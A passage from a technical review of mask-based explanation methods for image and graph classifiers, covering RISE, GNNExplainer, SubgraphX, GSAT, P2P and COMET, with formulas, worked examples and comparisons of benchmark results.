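The resulting masks exposed at least one wrong association. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the prediction more than the jar did, and the training photographs of this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. Blurring by hand can also refute an explanation. Another method had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

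Gradient descent requires access to the classifier's internals. *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, needs only its outputs. It hides random parts of the image many times and records the score each time. To make a mask, it drops cells of a coarse grid at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it slightly. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives the importance of pixel *i* as

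$$a_i=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,M_i\big]$$

For hard masks, RISE gives each pixel the average score over the masks that keep it. If the masks that keep a bird's bill score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the bill gets 0.8, while a patch of lake whose masks score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.47. An irrelevant pixel gets the average over all masks rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels are meaningful. RISE outperformed earlier methods on automatic tests that measure how the score responds to changes in the image, and did about as well at pointing to the object.

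### One masking network for all images

Searching afresh for every image is slow, and the mask can overfit to that image. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a network that outputs a mask in a single pass, at more than a hundred images per second. Its loss combines the deletion and preservation games:

$$L(m)=\lambda_1\mathrm{TV}(m)+\lambda_2\mathrm{AV}(m)-\log f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big)+\lambda_3 f_c\big(\Phi(x,1-m)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

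TV penalizes rough masks, and AV is the average mask value. The third term is small when the classifier assigns the class a high probability on the kept region, and the fourth is small when it assigns the class a low probability on the complement. Because of the exponent λ₄, lowering an already low probability still reduces the loss noticeably. With the ImageNet settings λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, lowering the probability on the complement from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 1.25. Without the exponent, it would reduce the loss by only 0.45.

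The masking network receives the image and the name of a class. Early versions always received the correct class, so they learned to ignore the name and mark the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by supplying a wrong class 30 percent of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. They also hid pixels with either blur or noisy colour, chosen at random, so that the network couldn't adapt to a single method.

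Dabkowski and Gal evaluated their masks by drawing a box around each one and comparing it with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. For the classifier GoogLeNet, 36.9 percent of the boxes were wrong, compared with 43.1 percent for Fong and Vedaldi's method and 46.3 percent for a box that always covers the middle of the image. This test measures plausibility, and it suits a network that outlines whole objects. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect to do well on it, because a deletion mask may cover only the decisive part of an object, or something beside it such as the spoon. Dabkowski and Gal also acknowledge that their masking network may have biases of its own.

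The Explainer of Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, outputs a separate mask for every class at once. During training, it merges the masks of all classes present in the image into a target mask *m*, taking the highest value at each pixel. It merges the masks of the absent classes into a non-target mask *n*. The loss has four terms:

$$L=L_c(x,Y,m)+\lambda_e L_e(x,1-m)+\lambda_a L_a(m,n,S)+\lambda_{tv}L_{tv}(m,n)$$

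*L_c* is the frozen classifier's error against the true labels *Y* when given only the target region. *L_e* is the negative entropy of the classifier's output on the complement, so training pushes that output towards equal probabilities for all classes, whereas Dabkowski and Gal's deletion term only lowers the probability of one class. *L_a* penalizes the average size of both merged masks and, for each class present, also penalizes a mask in the set *S* if its area is below a minimum or above a maximum. *L_tv* encourages smooth masks.

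Stalder and colleagues used VOC-2007, a set of photographs with twenty object classes, to test whether each mask was specific to its class. They applied the mask for "cat", "dog" or "person" to photographs containing a cat and measured the probability the classifier still gave to "cat". Without a mask, that probability averaged 72.8 percent. Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients.

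| Probability of "cat" (%) | Cat mask | Dog mask | Person mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| RISE | 49.6 | 41.9 | 36.0 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss, same network as the Explainer | 72.6 | 59.2 | 54.2 |

With twenty classes, a completely uncertain classifier would give "cat" a probability of 5 percent, so the Explainer's masks for the wrong classes hide almost everything the classifier could use. The Explainer learns which masks should be empty from the true labels, not the classifier's predictions. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the Explainer is still trained to leave the dog mask empty, although a user would want to know which part of the image led to the mistake. Stalder and colleagues chose the labels partly to get masks for objects that the classifier misses, and they concede that predictions may work better for a classifier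 with many false positives.

The Explainer's masks also resemble object outlines. On VOC-2007, with the VGG-16 classifier, they matched hand-drawn segmentations on 74.6 percent of pixels, compared with 59.6 percent for masks made with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. But an empty mask would get 66.3 percent, because most pixels are background. On the larger COCO-2014 set, with a ResNet-50, the Explainer got 65.3 percent, less than an empty mask's 70.4 percent. Matching an outline isn't the purpose of an explanation, though. For trains, the Explainer and the other methods all marked the tracks as well, probably because most training photographs of trains include tracks.

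Most of these objectives reward sufficiency, necessity or both through the classifier's scores. *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (2025) uses information theory instead. Like L2X, the method maximises the information that the selected features *X_S* share with the output *Y*, but it counts only what they add to the complement:

$$I(X_S;Y\mid X_{\bar S})=H(Y\mid X_{\bar S})-H(Y\mid X)$$

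*H* measures uncertainty. The last term is the same for every selection, so the best selection is the one whose complement leaves the output most uncertain. This is a version of the deletion game. Suppose an image contains two copies of a mark, and either copy is enough to determine a yes-or-no output. L2X's objective gives one copy the full score of one bit. The conditional objective gives one copy zero, because the other is still in the complement, and gives both together one bit. It therefore favours showing the user both marks, but if the selection can include only one, choosing either mark scores no better than choosing neither.

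The paper tests this method on small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, and reports higher predictive fidelity than existing methods. Predictive fidelity here is how often the classifier makes the same prediction when given only the selected patches. It therefore measures whether those patches are sufficient for the prediction, although the method's objective rewards selecting patches that are necessary for it.

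### Edge masks for graphs

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, is close to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game. It fits a soft mask over the edges of one graph at a time, and can also mask node features. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, describe its goal as maximising the mutual information between the original predictions and those on the masked graph. For a subgraph *G_S*, this information is

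$$I(Y;G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G_S)$$

The classifier is fixed, so *H(Y)* doesn't depend on the mask, and the method only has to make the classifier as certain as possible on the subgraph. Checking every subgraph would take too long, since even 26 edges allow about 67 million combinations. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a free number *Mᵢⱼ* and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p_f\big(\hat y\mid A\odot\sigma(M),X\big)+\lambda_1\sum_{ij}\sigma(M_{ij})+\lambda_2\sum_{ij}h\big(\sigma(M_{ij})\big)$$

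*A* is the matrix of edges, *X* contains the node features and *ŷ* is the classifier's own prediction. The sigmoid σ turns each unconstrained number into an edge weight between 0 and 1. The second term penalizes large masks. The third pushes weights towards 0 or 1 by penalizing their entropy *h*, which is highest at a weight of 0.5.

PGExplainer, from Luo and colleagues (2020), is the amortized counterpart. It trains one small network on the edges of all the graphs in a dataset. For the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, the network receives the vectors *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* that the classifier has computed for them, and outputs a score:

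$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i,z_j]\big)$$

During training, PGExplainer uses Gumbel-softmax sampling to turn edge scores into nearly hard masks, and it rewards masks that preserve the prediction. Once trained, it needs only one pass per graph. It always gives the same score to two edges whose endpoints have the same vectors, even in different graphs, whereas GNNExplainer fits each edge's score separately.

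Both methods score edges, so the highest-scoring ones may lie scattered across the graph. Yuan and colleagues consider connected subgraphs easier to understand, and their method, SubgraphX, searches for these directly:

$$G^*=\arg\max_{|G_i|\le N}\ \mathrm{Score}(f,G,G_i)$$

*N* limits the number of nodes, and every candidate *Gᵢ* must be connected.

### SubgraphX on a BA-2Motifs graph

A BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, 20 of them in the random base. In this example, the other five form a house. SubgraphX builds a search tree with the whole graph as its root. Each step removes one node and its edges, and if this splits the graph, only the largest piece is kept. The search considers the 12 nodes with the fewest neighbours, so it tends to remove the least connected nodes of the base first. A path ends when the subgraph reaches a preset size, such as five nodes.

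At each step the search takes the pruning action *a* with the largest value of

$$Q(a)+\lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}$$

*R(a)* is the score of the subgraph that remains after the action. *C(a)* is the number of times the search has taken the action, and *Q(a)* is the average score of the final subgraphs reached through it. Suppose λ is 10, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on this dataset. Pruning a loose end of the base has *R* = 0.40 and *Q* = 0.42, while pruning the roof of the house has 0.15 for both. After three visits to the loose end and one to the roof, the values are 2.42 and 1.65, so the search prunes the loose end again. After six visits to the loose end and still only one to the roof, they are 1.93 and 2.13, so the search tries the roof again, which guards against a misleading first result.

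The score is a Shapley value. This concept from game theory divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds to every possible team of the others. SubgraphX treats the whole candidate subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. "Nearby" means within three steps, because the classifier has three layers. With *P* for the set of players,

$$\phi(G_i)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{G_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\big[f(S\cup\{G_i\})-f(S)\big]$$

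Suppose the candidate is the house and only two nodes, *a* and *b*, are nearby. The table gives invented probabilities for the label "house".

| Other nodes present | Without the house | With the house | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| *a* | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 1/6 |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 1/6 |
| *a* and *b* | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 0.45. A candidate with the four walls of the house and one node of the base would probably score lower, because the roof would then be a separate player and would be missing from half the combinations on average.

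There are too many combinations in a real graph to try them all, so SubgraphX averages over 100 random ones. Even then, one search path from 25 nodes to five can take 48,000 runs of the classifier, because it can involve 20 prunings with 12 options each, and every option needs 200 runs.

In Yuan and colleagues' example, SubgraphX returned exactly the house when the classifier correctly recognised it. When the classifier misclassified a graph with a ring, SubgraphX selected a subgraph that missed the ring, which fits the mistake. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer returned disconnected edges in both cases. Yuan and colleagues also compared the methods on 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset recording which substances pass from the blood into the brain. They measured fidelity as the drop in the prediction after removing the explanation.

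| | Seconds per graph | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 seconds of training | 0.18 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |

The comparison somewhat favours SubgraphX, because its score averages a set of differences that includes the drop after removing a subgraph from the full graph. GNNExplainer instead looks for a subgraph that is sufficient on its own.

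SubgraphX also keeps the edges of the nodes it hides and only sets their features to zero, because graph classifiers react strongly to changes in structure. Hidden nodes can therefore still relay messages. In a path A–B–C, suppose A starts with 1 and C with 0, and SubgraphX hides B by setting it to 0. If every node adds its neighbours' values to its own in each round, B holds 1 after the first round and passes it on to C in the second. Likewise, when SubgraphX measures the prediction "without the house", the edges of the house are still in the graph.

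Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, also object that Shapley values depend on predictions for random sets of nodes, which are often disconnected and unlike anything in the training data. Their method, MAGE, scores a disconnected set as the sum of the classifier's outputs for its connected pieces. It also looks for several subgraphs at once, including ones that count against the prediction. On ten datasets, its explanations were up to 27.55 percent more accurate than those of the best competing method. However, adding these outputs assumes that the pieces don't influence each other, and a classifier that pools all nodes into one vector can respond to a combination of distant parts.

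### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

Tests of new explainers often use a single type of classifier. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022; final version 2025) compares 12 explainers on eight GNN architectures and six synthetic datasets, four for graph classification and two for node classification. It measures plausibility by comparing masks with the planted pattern. For graph classification, its fidelity score combines how well the prediction is preserved when the classifier receives only the explanation and how much the prediction drops when the explanation is removed.

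For whole graphs, SubgraphX had the best average rank across architectures on both measures, and explainers that score edges generally did better than those that score nodes. For single nodes, GNNExplainer had the best average rank, but explainers that score nodes did better as a group, partly because PGExplainer did very poorly. On whole graphs, GCN, a simple and widely used architecture, was the easiest to explain and GIN was the hardest, although the version of GIN in the study was hardly more complex than GCN. Longa and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCN. A ranking from one architecture therefore may not apply to another.

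The planted pattern often wasn't what the classifier had learned. In one dataset, the graphs of one class contain a three-by-three grid of nodes, but a single square is enough to tell the classes apart. An explainer that correctly reports a square gets a lower plausibility score because it leaves out the rest of the grid. In another dataset, the label depends on the number of star-shaped patterns. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks one or two stars without the rest of the graph, every network predicted the class for three or four stars, so the supposedly correct explanation was not sufficient for any of them.

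Many networks were also "lazy", Longa and colleagues' term for learning to recognise one class and predicting the other whenever evidence for the first is missing. This happened even on a dataset whose classes differ only in whether a house is blue or green. No explainer reached high fidelity for both classes on the same network. A BA-2Motifs classifier could likewise detect only houses and label every other graph "ring". No subgraph would then be the reason for a "ring" label, but an explainer would still return one. Longa and colleagues call explanations for such default classes useless and potentially misleading.

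### Post-hoc search against joint training

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argue that post-hoc search is inferior in principle. Their own model, GSAT, trains selector and predictor together and adds noise to limit how much information the selected edges carry. They write the post-hoc approach as two separate steps:

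$$\tilde\theta=\arg\max_\theta I\big(f_\theta(G);Y\big),\qquad \tilde\phi=\arg\max_\phi I\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(g_\phi(G));Y\big)\ \ \text{with } g_\phi(G)\in\Omega$$

The first step trains the classifier on whole graphs. The second freezes it and trains a selector *g* that may output only subgraphs from an allowed set Ω, such as those below a certain size. Miao and colleagues compare the second step to a single projection from the trained classifier to the nearest combination of classifier and selector that satisfies the constraint. This projection generally doesn't reach the best combination, which joint training can find by adjusting both parts.

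They expect this to cause trouble in two ways. A classifier trained on whole graphs may not recognise the evidence in a subgraph, so the selector gets poor guidance. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and its explanations were poor. If the selector is trained further, it may find edges that lower the loss on the training graphs only by chance. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and another post-hoc method, GraphMask, selected good explanations in the first five to ten passes through the data, while the loss was still high. The explanations then became much worse as the loss fell. A user without annotated explanations wouldn't know when to stop training.

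The results also depended on which classifier was being explained. Miao and colleagues trained ten classifiers from different random starting points, all with about 100 percent accuracy on BA-2Motifs and 90 percent on MUTAG. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the explanation AUC, which is the probability, in percent, that an edge in the annotated explanation scores higher than an edge outside it. Random scores would give 50. IB-subgraph and DIR also train the selector and predictor together.

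| | Training | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Post-hoc | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 59.0 ± 2.0 |
| PGExplainer | Post-hoc | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.3 ± 4.3 |
| GraphMask | Post-hoc | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 73.1 ± 6.4 |
| IB-subgraph | Joint | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 91.0 ± 6.6 | 51.2 ± 5.1 |
| DIR | Joint | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 64.4 ± 28.8 | 32.4 ± 9.4 |
| GSAT | Joint | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 |
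| GSAT, starting from a trained classifier | Joint | 97.4 ± 1.8 | 97.8 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.5 |

GSAT is clearly ahead, but the table doesn't show that joint training is enough. On MNIST-75sp, DIR did worse than random scores and IB-subgraph did hardly better, while all three post-hoc methods beat both. IB-subgraph's results on BA-2Motifs and DIR's on MUTAG also varied more between runs than those of any post-hoc method. GSAT's advantage must come at least partly from how it limits information.

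The AUC also measures plausibility, since it scores agreement with annotations. If one MUTAG classifier relies on nitro groups and another on carbon rings, a faithful explainer should give different explanations for them, and at least one will get a low AUC. Variation between classifiers is a fault only if the classifiers use the same evidence, which Miao and colleagues did not test. The decline on MUTAG could mean that the selector found meaningless edges, much as Fong and Vedaldi's search found swirls on a cup, or that it moved closer to what the classifier uses.

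The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Miao and colleagues write for scientists who want to find the patterns in their data that determine a label, such as which part of a molecule makes it soluble. These scientists use the classifier only as a tool, so they can replace it with a better one. But someone who has to find out why a classifier already in use rejected a particular image or molecule needs an explanation of that classifier. A jointly trained model is a different model and may reach the same label from other evidence. For example, Fong and Vedaldi's classifier relied on the spoon, and training a new model that selected the jar of chocolate sauce would not have changed that.

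Fine-tuning GSAT from a trained classifier, as in the last row of the table, is a compromise. Miao and colleagues report that it almost never lowers accuracy and often gives better explanations than training from scratch. But it changes the classifier's weights, so the explanations apply to the fine-tuned classifier, not to decisions the original has already made.

Post-hoc methods test the deployed classifier on masked inputs, which it doesn't receive in normal use, so their results are subject to the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues measured. Joint training reduces that bias but doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Longa and colleagues cite studies in which the explanations that self-explainable GNNs produce are often unfaithful.

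## Image classifiers that select regions before they predict

The unit that an image selector keeps or hides can be a single pixel, a square patch on a fixed grid, a superpixel, or an object part such as a bird's head. The joint objective favours small rationales whatever the unit, but a rationale with few pixels may still contain nearly all the information in an image.

### Pixels, patches, superpixels and parts

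In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues tested how few pixels an image classifier needs. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They hid pixels from a trained classifier one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least, until 5 percent of the image (about 51 pixels) was left. They then trained new classifiers on these remnants. A ResNet-18 classified 95.0 percent of the test remnants correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same architecture on full images. Four people classified 19 percent of such remnants correctly, when guessing would give 10 percent.

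The choice of pixels matters, because a ResNet-18 trained on a random 5 percent of each image's pixels reached only 51.3 percent accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset that people don't notice. The positions of the pixels may also contribute, since a classifier that had seen the whole image chose them. When a ResNet-18 trained on full images received pixels chosen with a different ResNet-18, it classified only 25.8 percent of the images correctly. The problem also occurs in larger images. For an ImageNet photograph of a pizza, the pixels that sufficed for 90 percent confidence lay mostly on the outline of the plate and on the table.

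The evenly spaced mask described earlier, from Vandenhirtz and Vogt, needs no selector. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that received 20 percent of the pixels was right 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.8 percent for the full image. This result exaggerates how few pixels the classifier needs, because they had enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels. Each original pixel became a block of 49, and about ten of those stayed visible. Their result on ImageNet-9, which consists of ordinary photographs, is better evidence. There, 30 percent of the pixels gave 93.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.5 percent for the full image.

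Selectors trained on pixels find such solutions. InfoMask, an older method that masks single pixels, reached 94.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet-9 in the same experiments. About 38.6 percent of the pixels it selected lay on the object, almost the same as the 38.5 percent expected from random selection.

Larger units prevent this, because hiding a whole region removes content that its neighbours don't repeat. Square patches are the simplest, but their borders don't follow the objects in the image, so one patch may contain half of a bird's bill and part of the lake behind it. Superpixels follow edges in the image. Object parts, which iFAM uses, are closest to how people describe a picture, but a model first has to discover them, and the designer has to choose how many there are.

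### P2P step by step

P2P, the model Vandenhirtz and Vogt propose, selects superpixels. SLIC, a standard algorithm that requires no training, first divides the image into about 100 of them. Replacing SLIC with another algorithm changed accuracy by about half a point on the two datasets they tried.

The selector then computes a score and a short vector for every pixel and averages both within each region. For region *j*, this gives a mean score μⱼ and a vector *Eⱼ*. P2P doesn't turn each score into a probability separately. It draws the scores of all regions together from a normal distribution with means μ and covariances

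$$\Sigma_{jk}=E_j\cdot E_k,$$

and a sigmoid turns each drawn score into a probability *pⱼ* of keeping the region. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for a bird's bill, (0.8, 0.6, 0) for its head and (0, 0, 1) for a patch of water. The covariance is 0.8 between bill and head and 0 between bill and water. When the bill's score comes out higher than its mean, the head's score usually does too, while the water's is unaffected. The selector can thus learn which regions are useful together. Because the vectors have three entries, P2P can also display them as colours, and regions of similar colour are those that the selector treats as related.

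P2P uses Gumbel-softmax to sample a training mask from the region probabilities, and it turns every pixel in a hidden region black. At test time, it keeps every region with a probability above 0.5.

The size penalty depends on the share of the image that the selector expects to keep:

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j}p_j\,|R_j|$$

*H* and *W* are the height and width of the image, and |*Rⱼ*| is the number of pixels in region *j*. Counting regions instead of pixels would have encouraged the selector to pick large ones. With *x_m* for the masked image, the full training loss is

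$$-\log q_{\mathrm{pred}}(y\mid x_m)+\lambda_1P+\lambda_2\lVert\Sigma\rVert_1$$

The size penalty *P* is −log(1 − *p̄*) when the expected share exceeds a limit τ, and zero otherwise. With λ₁ = 10, as in the experiments, and a limit of 30 percent, the weighted penalty is 6.9 if the expected share is half the image, 3.7 if it is 31 percent, and zero if it is 29 percent. The designer can therefore set the size of the rationale directly instead of finding a suitable penalty by trial and error. The last term keeps the covariances small.

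Some images need more evidence than others, so P2P varies its limit, τ, by image. During training, it draws a new τ between 5 and 100 percent for each image and gives it to the selector as an extra input. At test time, it starts with a low limit and raises it step by step until the predictor assigns some class a probability of at least δ. This rule depends only on the predictor's certainty, not on which class is most probable. If P2P chose a class first and then searched for a mask that supported it, the prediction would no longer come from the mask. Each step requires another pass through both networks.

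Changing the required certainty δ trades accuracy against the size of the rationale. COCO-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of objects, such as beds, cats and clocks. All figures in the table except δ are percentages.

| δ | COCO-10: image shown | COCO-10: accuracy | COCO-10: selected pixels on the object | ImageNet: image shown | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21.4 | 82.9 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 68.7 |
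| 0.90 | 26.5 | 86.6 | 52.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.7 | 89.5 | 47.0 | 73.0 | 70.2 |

On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, even the lowest setting shows almost half of the average photograph.

### Accuracy and localization

Vandenhirtz and Vogt compared P2P with five other methods, using the same pretrained networks. REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, first trains the predictor on randomly masked images, so that it can't learn to decode labels from the selector's masks, and then freezes the predictor and trains a selector for it. RB-AEM trains the same way but uses smooth blobs instead of scattered random pixels, because nearby pixels tend to belong together. DiET looks for masks on which a modified copy of a trained classifier makes the same predictions as the original. B-cos, which has no selector, constrains a network's weights to align with relevant patterns in the input, which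 yields a contribution for each pixel. *Comprehensive Attribution* (Zhang, Lee and Wang, 2024) introduced COMET, which trains a selector and a predictor jointly but uses a soft mask.

In the table, localization is the share of selected pixels that lie on the annotated object. The percentage after each dataset's name is the approximate average share of the image that P2P showed, and the other masks matched that share.

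| | CIFAR-10 (20%), accuracy | COCO-10 (40%), accuracy | ImageNet (50%), accuracy | ImageNet-9 (30%), accuracy | COCO-10, localization | ImageNet-9, localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 95.8 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 94.5 | – | – |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 94.6 | 86.8 | 70.7 | 93.9 | – | – |
| Random selection | – | – | – | – | 25.5 | 38.5 |
| DiET | 56.0 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 30.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
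| RB-AEM | 78.0 | 73.0 | 57.8 | 81.7 | 24.6 | 32.5 |
| REAL-X | 90.4 | 84.0 | 69.1 | 89.3 | 33.3 | 56.1 |
| B-cos | 93.8 | 84.5 | 58.3 | 92.2 | 34.6 | 53.3 |
| COMET | 94.4 | 88.4 | 70.9 | 94.1 | 36.4 | 63.7 |
| P2P | 94.5 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 94.4 | 47.0 | 69.3 |

P2P has the best localization and roughly matches full-image accuracy on three of the four datasets. On ImageNet, REAL-X, COMET and the evenly spaced mask are slightly more accurate than P2P. Raising δ to 0.99 would make P2P more accurate than REAL-X, but would require showing 73 percent of each image.

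Localization tests plausibility, and it penalizes selecting background even when that background helps the prediction, as pillows may help to identify beds in COCO-10. Vandenhirtz and Vogt therefore also used BAM, a dataset that pastes objects onto unrelated scenes. The label is either the object or the scene, and the other gives no information about it. When the label was the object, 83.0 percent of the pixels P2P selected were in the right place, compared with 82.9 percent for COMET. When it was the scene, the figures were 98.2 percent for P2P and 98.5 percent for COMET. P2P's lead over COMET on ordinary photographs may therefore come partly from staying closer to object outlines rather than from finding the evidence better.

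REAL-X does worse on natural images than its design would suggest. Vandenhirtz and Vogt, like Zhang and colleagues, attribute this to the frozen predictor, which learned from random masks and can't adapt to the structured ones the selector produces. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) add in *Hide&Seek* that such a predictor must handle every possible subset of features, whose number grows exponentially. When Zhang and colleagues trained all methods from scratch, REAL-X reached 66.1 percent on ImageNet-9, compared with 91.2 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18. With pretrained networks, it was about five points below the full-image classifier.

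### Incompleteness and interlocking

COMET addresses two problems with joint training. One, which Zhang and colleagues call incompleteness, is that a sufficient rationale can leave out other evidence, as in the earlier triangle example. B-cos, for instance, highlighted mainly a duck's beak. The omission may not matter for a duck, but a doctor using a highlighted scan to find tumours needs to see all of them.

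The other problem, interlocking, concerns how training starts. An untrained selector picks regions more or less at random, and the predictor learns whatever it can from them. The selector's gradient then passes through this predictor, so it favours the kind of region that the predictor already knows. Both can get stuck with a poor selection. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this on ImageNet-9 by measuring the prediction loss for four combinations:

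| | Predictor trained on objects | Predictor trained on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows the object | 0.0027 | 0.0298 |
| Selector shows the background | 0.0320 | 0.0080 |

Suppose training has reached the lower right cell. If only the selector changes and shows the object, the loss rises from 0.0080 to 0.0298. If only the predictor changes, the loss rises to 0.0320. Reaching the best combination, in the upper left, requires both to change together. Zhang and colleagues treat the backgrounds as noise, but a loss of 0.0080 means the predictor could use them to tell the classes apart, either through real correlations or by memorising the images.

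COMET adds a third network, the detector. It is an ordinary classifier that trains on full images and then stays frozen, so a poor selector can't mislead it. With a soft mask *S(x)* and the average colour *q* of the dataset, the predictor and the detector receive complementary images:

$$x_s=S(x)\odot x+(1-S(x))\odot q,\qquad x_{1-s}=(1-S(x))\odot x+S(x)\odot q$$

The selector and predictor minimise

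$$L_P(x_s)-a\,L_D(x_{1-s})+b\,\max\big(\overline{S(x)}-t,\,0\big)$$

*L_P* and *L_D* are the classification losses of the predictor and the detector, and the last term penalizes an average mask value above *t*. The formula resembles Dabkowski and Gal's combination of the preservation and deletion games, except that COMET trains its predictor along with the mask.

Zhang and colleagues use *a* = 5, *b* = 100 and *t* = 0.1. Suppose the selector shows only background, and the detector still gives the correct one of nine classes a probability of 0.9 from the complement. The detector's loss is then 0.105, which lowers the total by 0.5. If the selector moves the object into the rationale and leaves the detector undecided among the nine classes, the detector's loss rises to 2.20 and lowers the total by 11. This gain of about 10.5 can move the selector out of an interlocked state. But a mask with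 an average value of 0.2 adds 10 to the total, so including an object that fills a fifth of the picture barely lowers the total, and a larger object may have to stay partly hidden. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single size limit works poorly for objects of different sizes.

They prove that the best selector leaves no information about the label in the complement, provided that the detector estimates the class probabilities of masked images correctly. A detector trained only on full images may estimate them incorrectly because of the missingness bias described earlier. The detector's loss also has no upper limit, so a selector can gain more by making the detector confidently wrong than by making it uncertain. Stalder and colleagues' entropy term avoids this weakness because it is lowest when all classes are equally likely.

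COMET was more accurate than a ResNet-18 given full images, scoring 94.3 against 91.2 percent on ImageNet-9 and 56.5 against 40.2 percent on NICO++, which has 60 classes and only about 11,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing noise helps the predictor. Extra capacity may also account for part of the gain, because the selector is a second network that processes the whole image and can pass information to the predictor through the soft mask.

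The most direct evidence for completeness comes from artificial pictures of plants, in which the colour of either the flower or the stem determines the class. COMET scored 72.5 for overlap between the highlighted part and the part that determined the class, while B-cos scored 39.2. After training on random labels, COMET scored only 5.8, so its maps depend on what it has learned and don't simply trace the plant. Removing the detector caused the degenerate behaviour it was meant to prevent, and accuracy dropped sharply.

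### Inverting the mask

Vandenhirtz and Vogt doubt that COMET's predictions come from the regions it highlights. They built a version of COMET that inverts the mask before the predictor receives the image, brightening the supposedly unimportant regions and dimming the important ones. If the mask determined what the predictor could use, accuracy should have dropped.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | COCO-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet-9 |
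|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 94.4 | 88.4 | 70.9 | 94.1 |
| COMET with inverted mask | 95.1 | 88.0 | 69.7 | 94.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed, although on ImageNet-9 the share of highlighted pixels that were on the object fell from 63.7 to 24.2 percent. Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that the predictions don't depend on the mask.

Zhang and colleagues had found a seemingly opposite result. When they removed the 5 percent of pixels with the highest mask values, COMET's accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell from 94.3 to 10.6 percent, about the level of guessing. Both results can be true because a predictor may rely on the bright pixels and fail without them, even if the dimmed pixels still contain enough information to classify the image. The inverted mask shows that dimming removes very little information, as one would expect from a soft mask, but it doesn't show that the original predictor uses the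 dimmed regions.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt also tested this by keeping only the 40 percent of pixels that COMET ranked highest on COCO-10 and blackening the rest. The prediction stayed the same for only about 60 percent of images, so the dimmed regions mattered for many of the others. Part of the effect could come from the black fill, since COMET never trained with completely hidden regions. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also used different networks from those of Zhang and colleagues, and they took the loss function from COMET's published code because the one in the paper gave much lower accuracy. Their criticism therefore applies most clearly to the version they ran. Still, someone looking at a COMET map can't assume that the dark areas had no effect on the prediction.

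### AIM: hard masks on feature maps

Hard masks avoid dimming, but they leak information in another way if the model applies them late. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) places binary masks on the feature maps of a convolutional network. Its main network, ConvNeXt-tiny, turns an image into successively coarser grids of features, from 56 by 56 cells down to 7 by 7. AIM then works back from the coarsest grid. At each stage, a small network selects which cells to keep, and Gumbel-softmax makes the selection binary. AIM multiplies the features by this mask, enlarges the result and adds it to the masked features of the next finer grid. Each stage also has its own classifier, whose loss trains the mask network to select useful cells.

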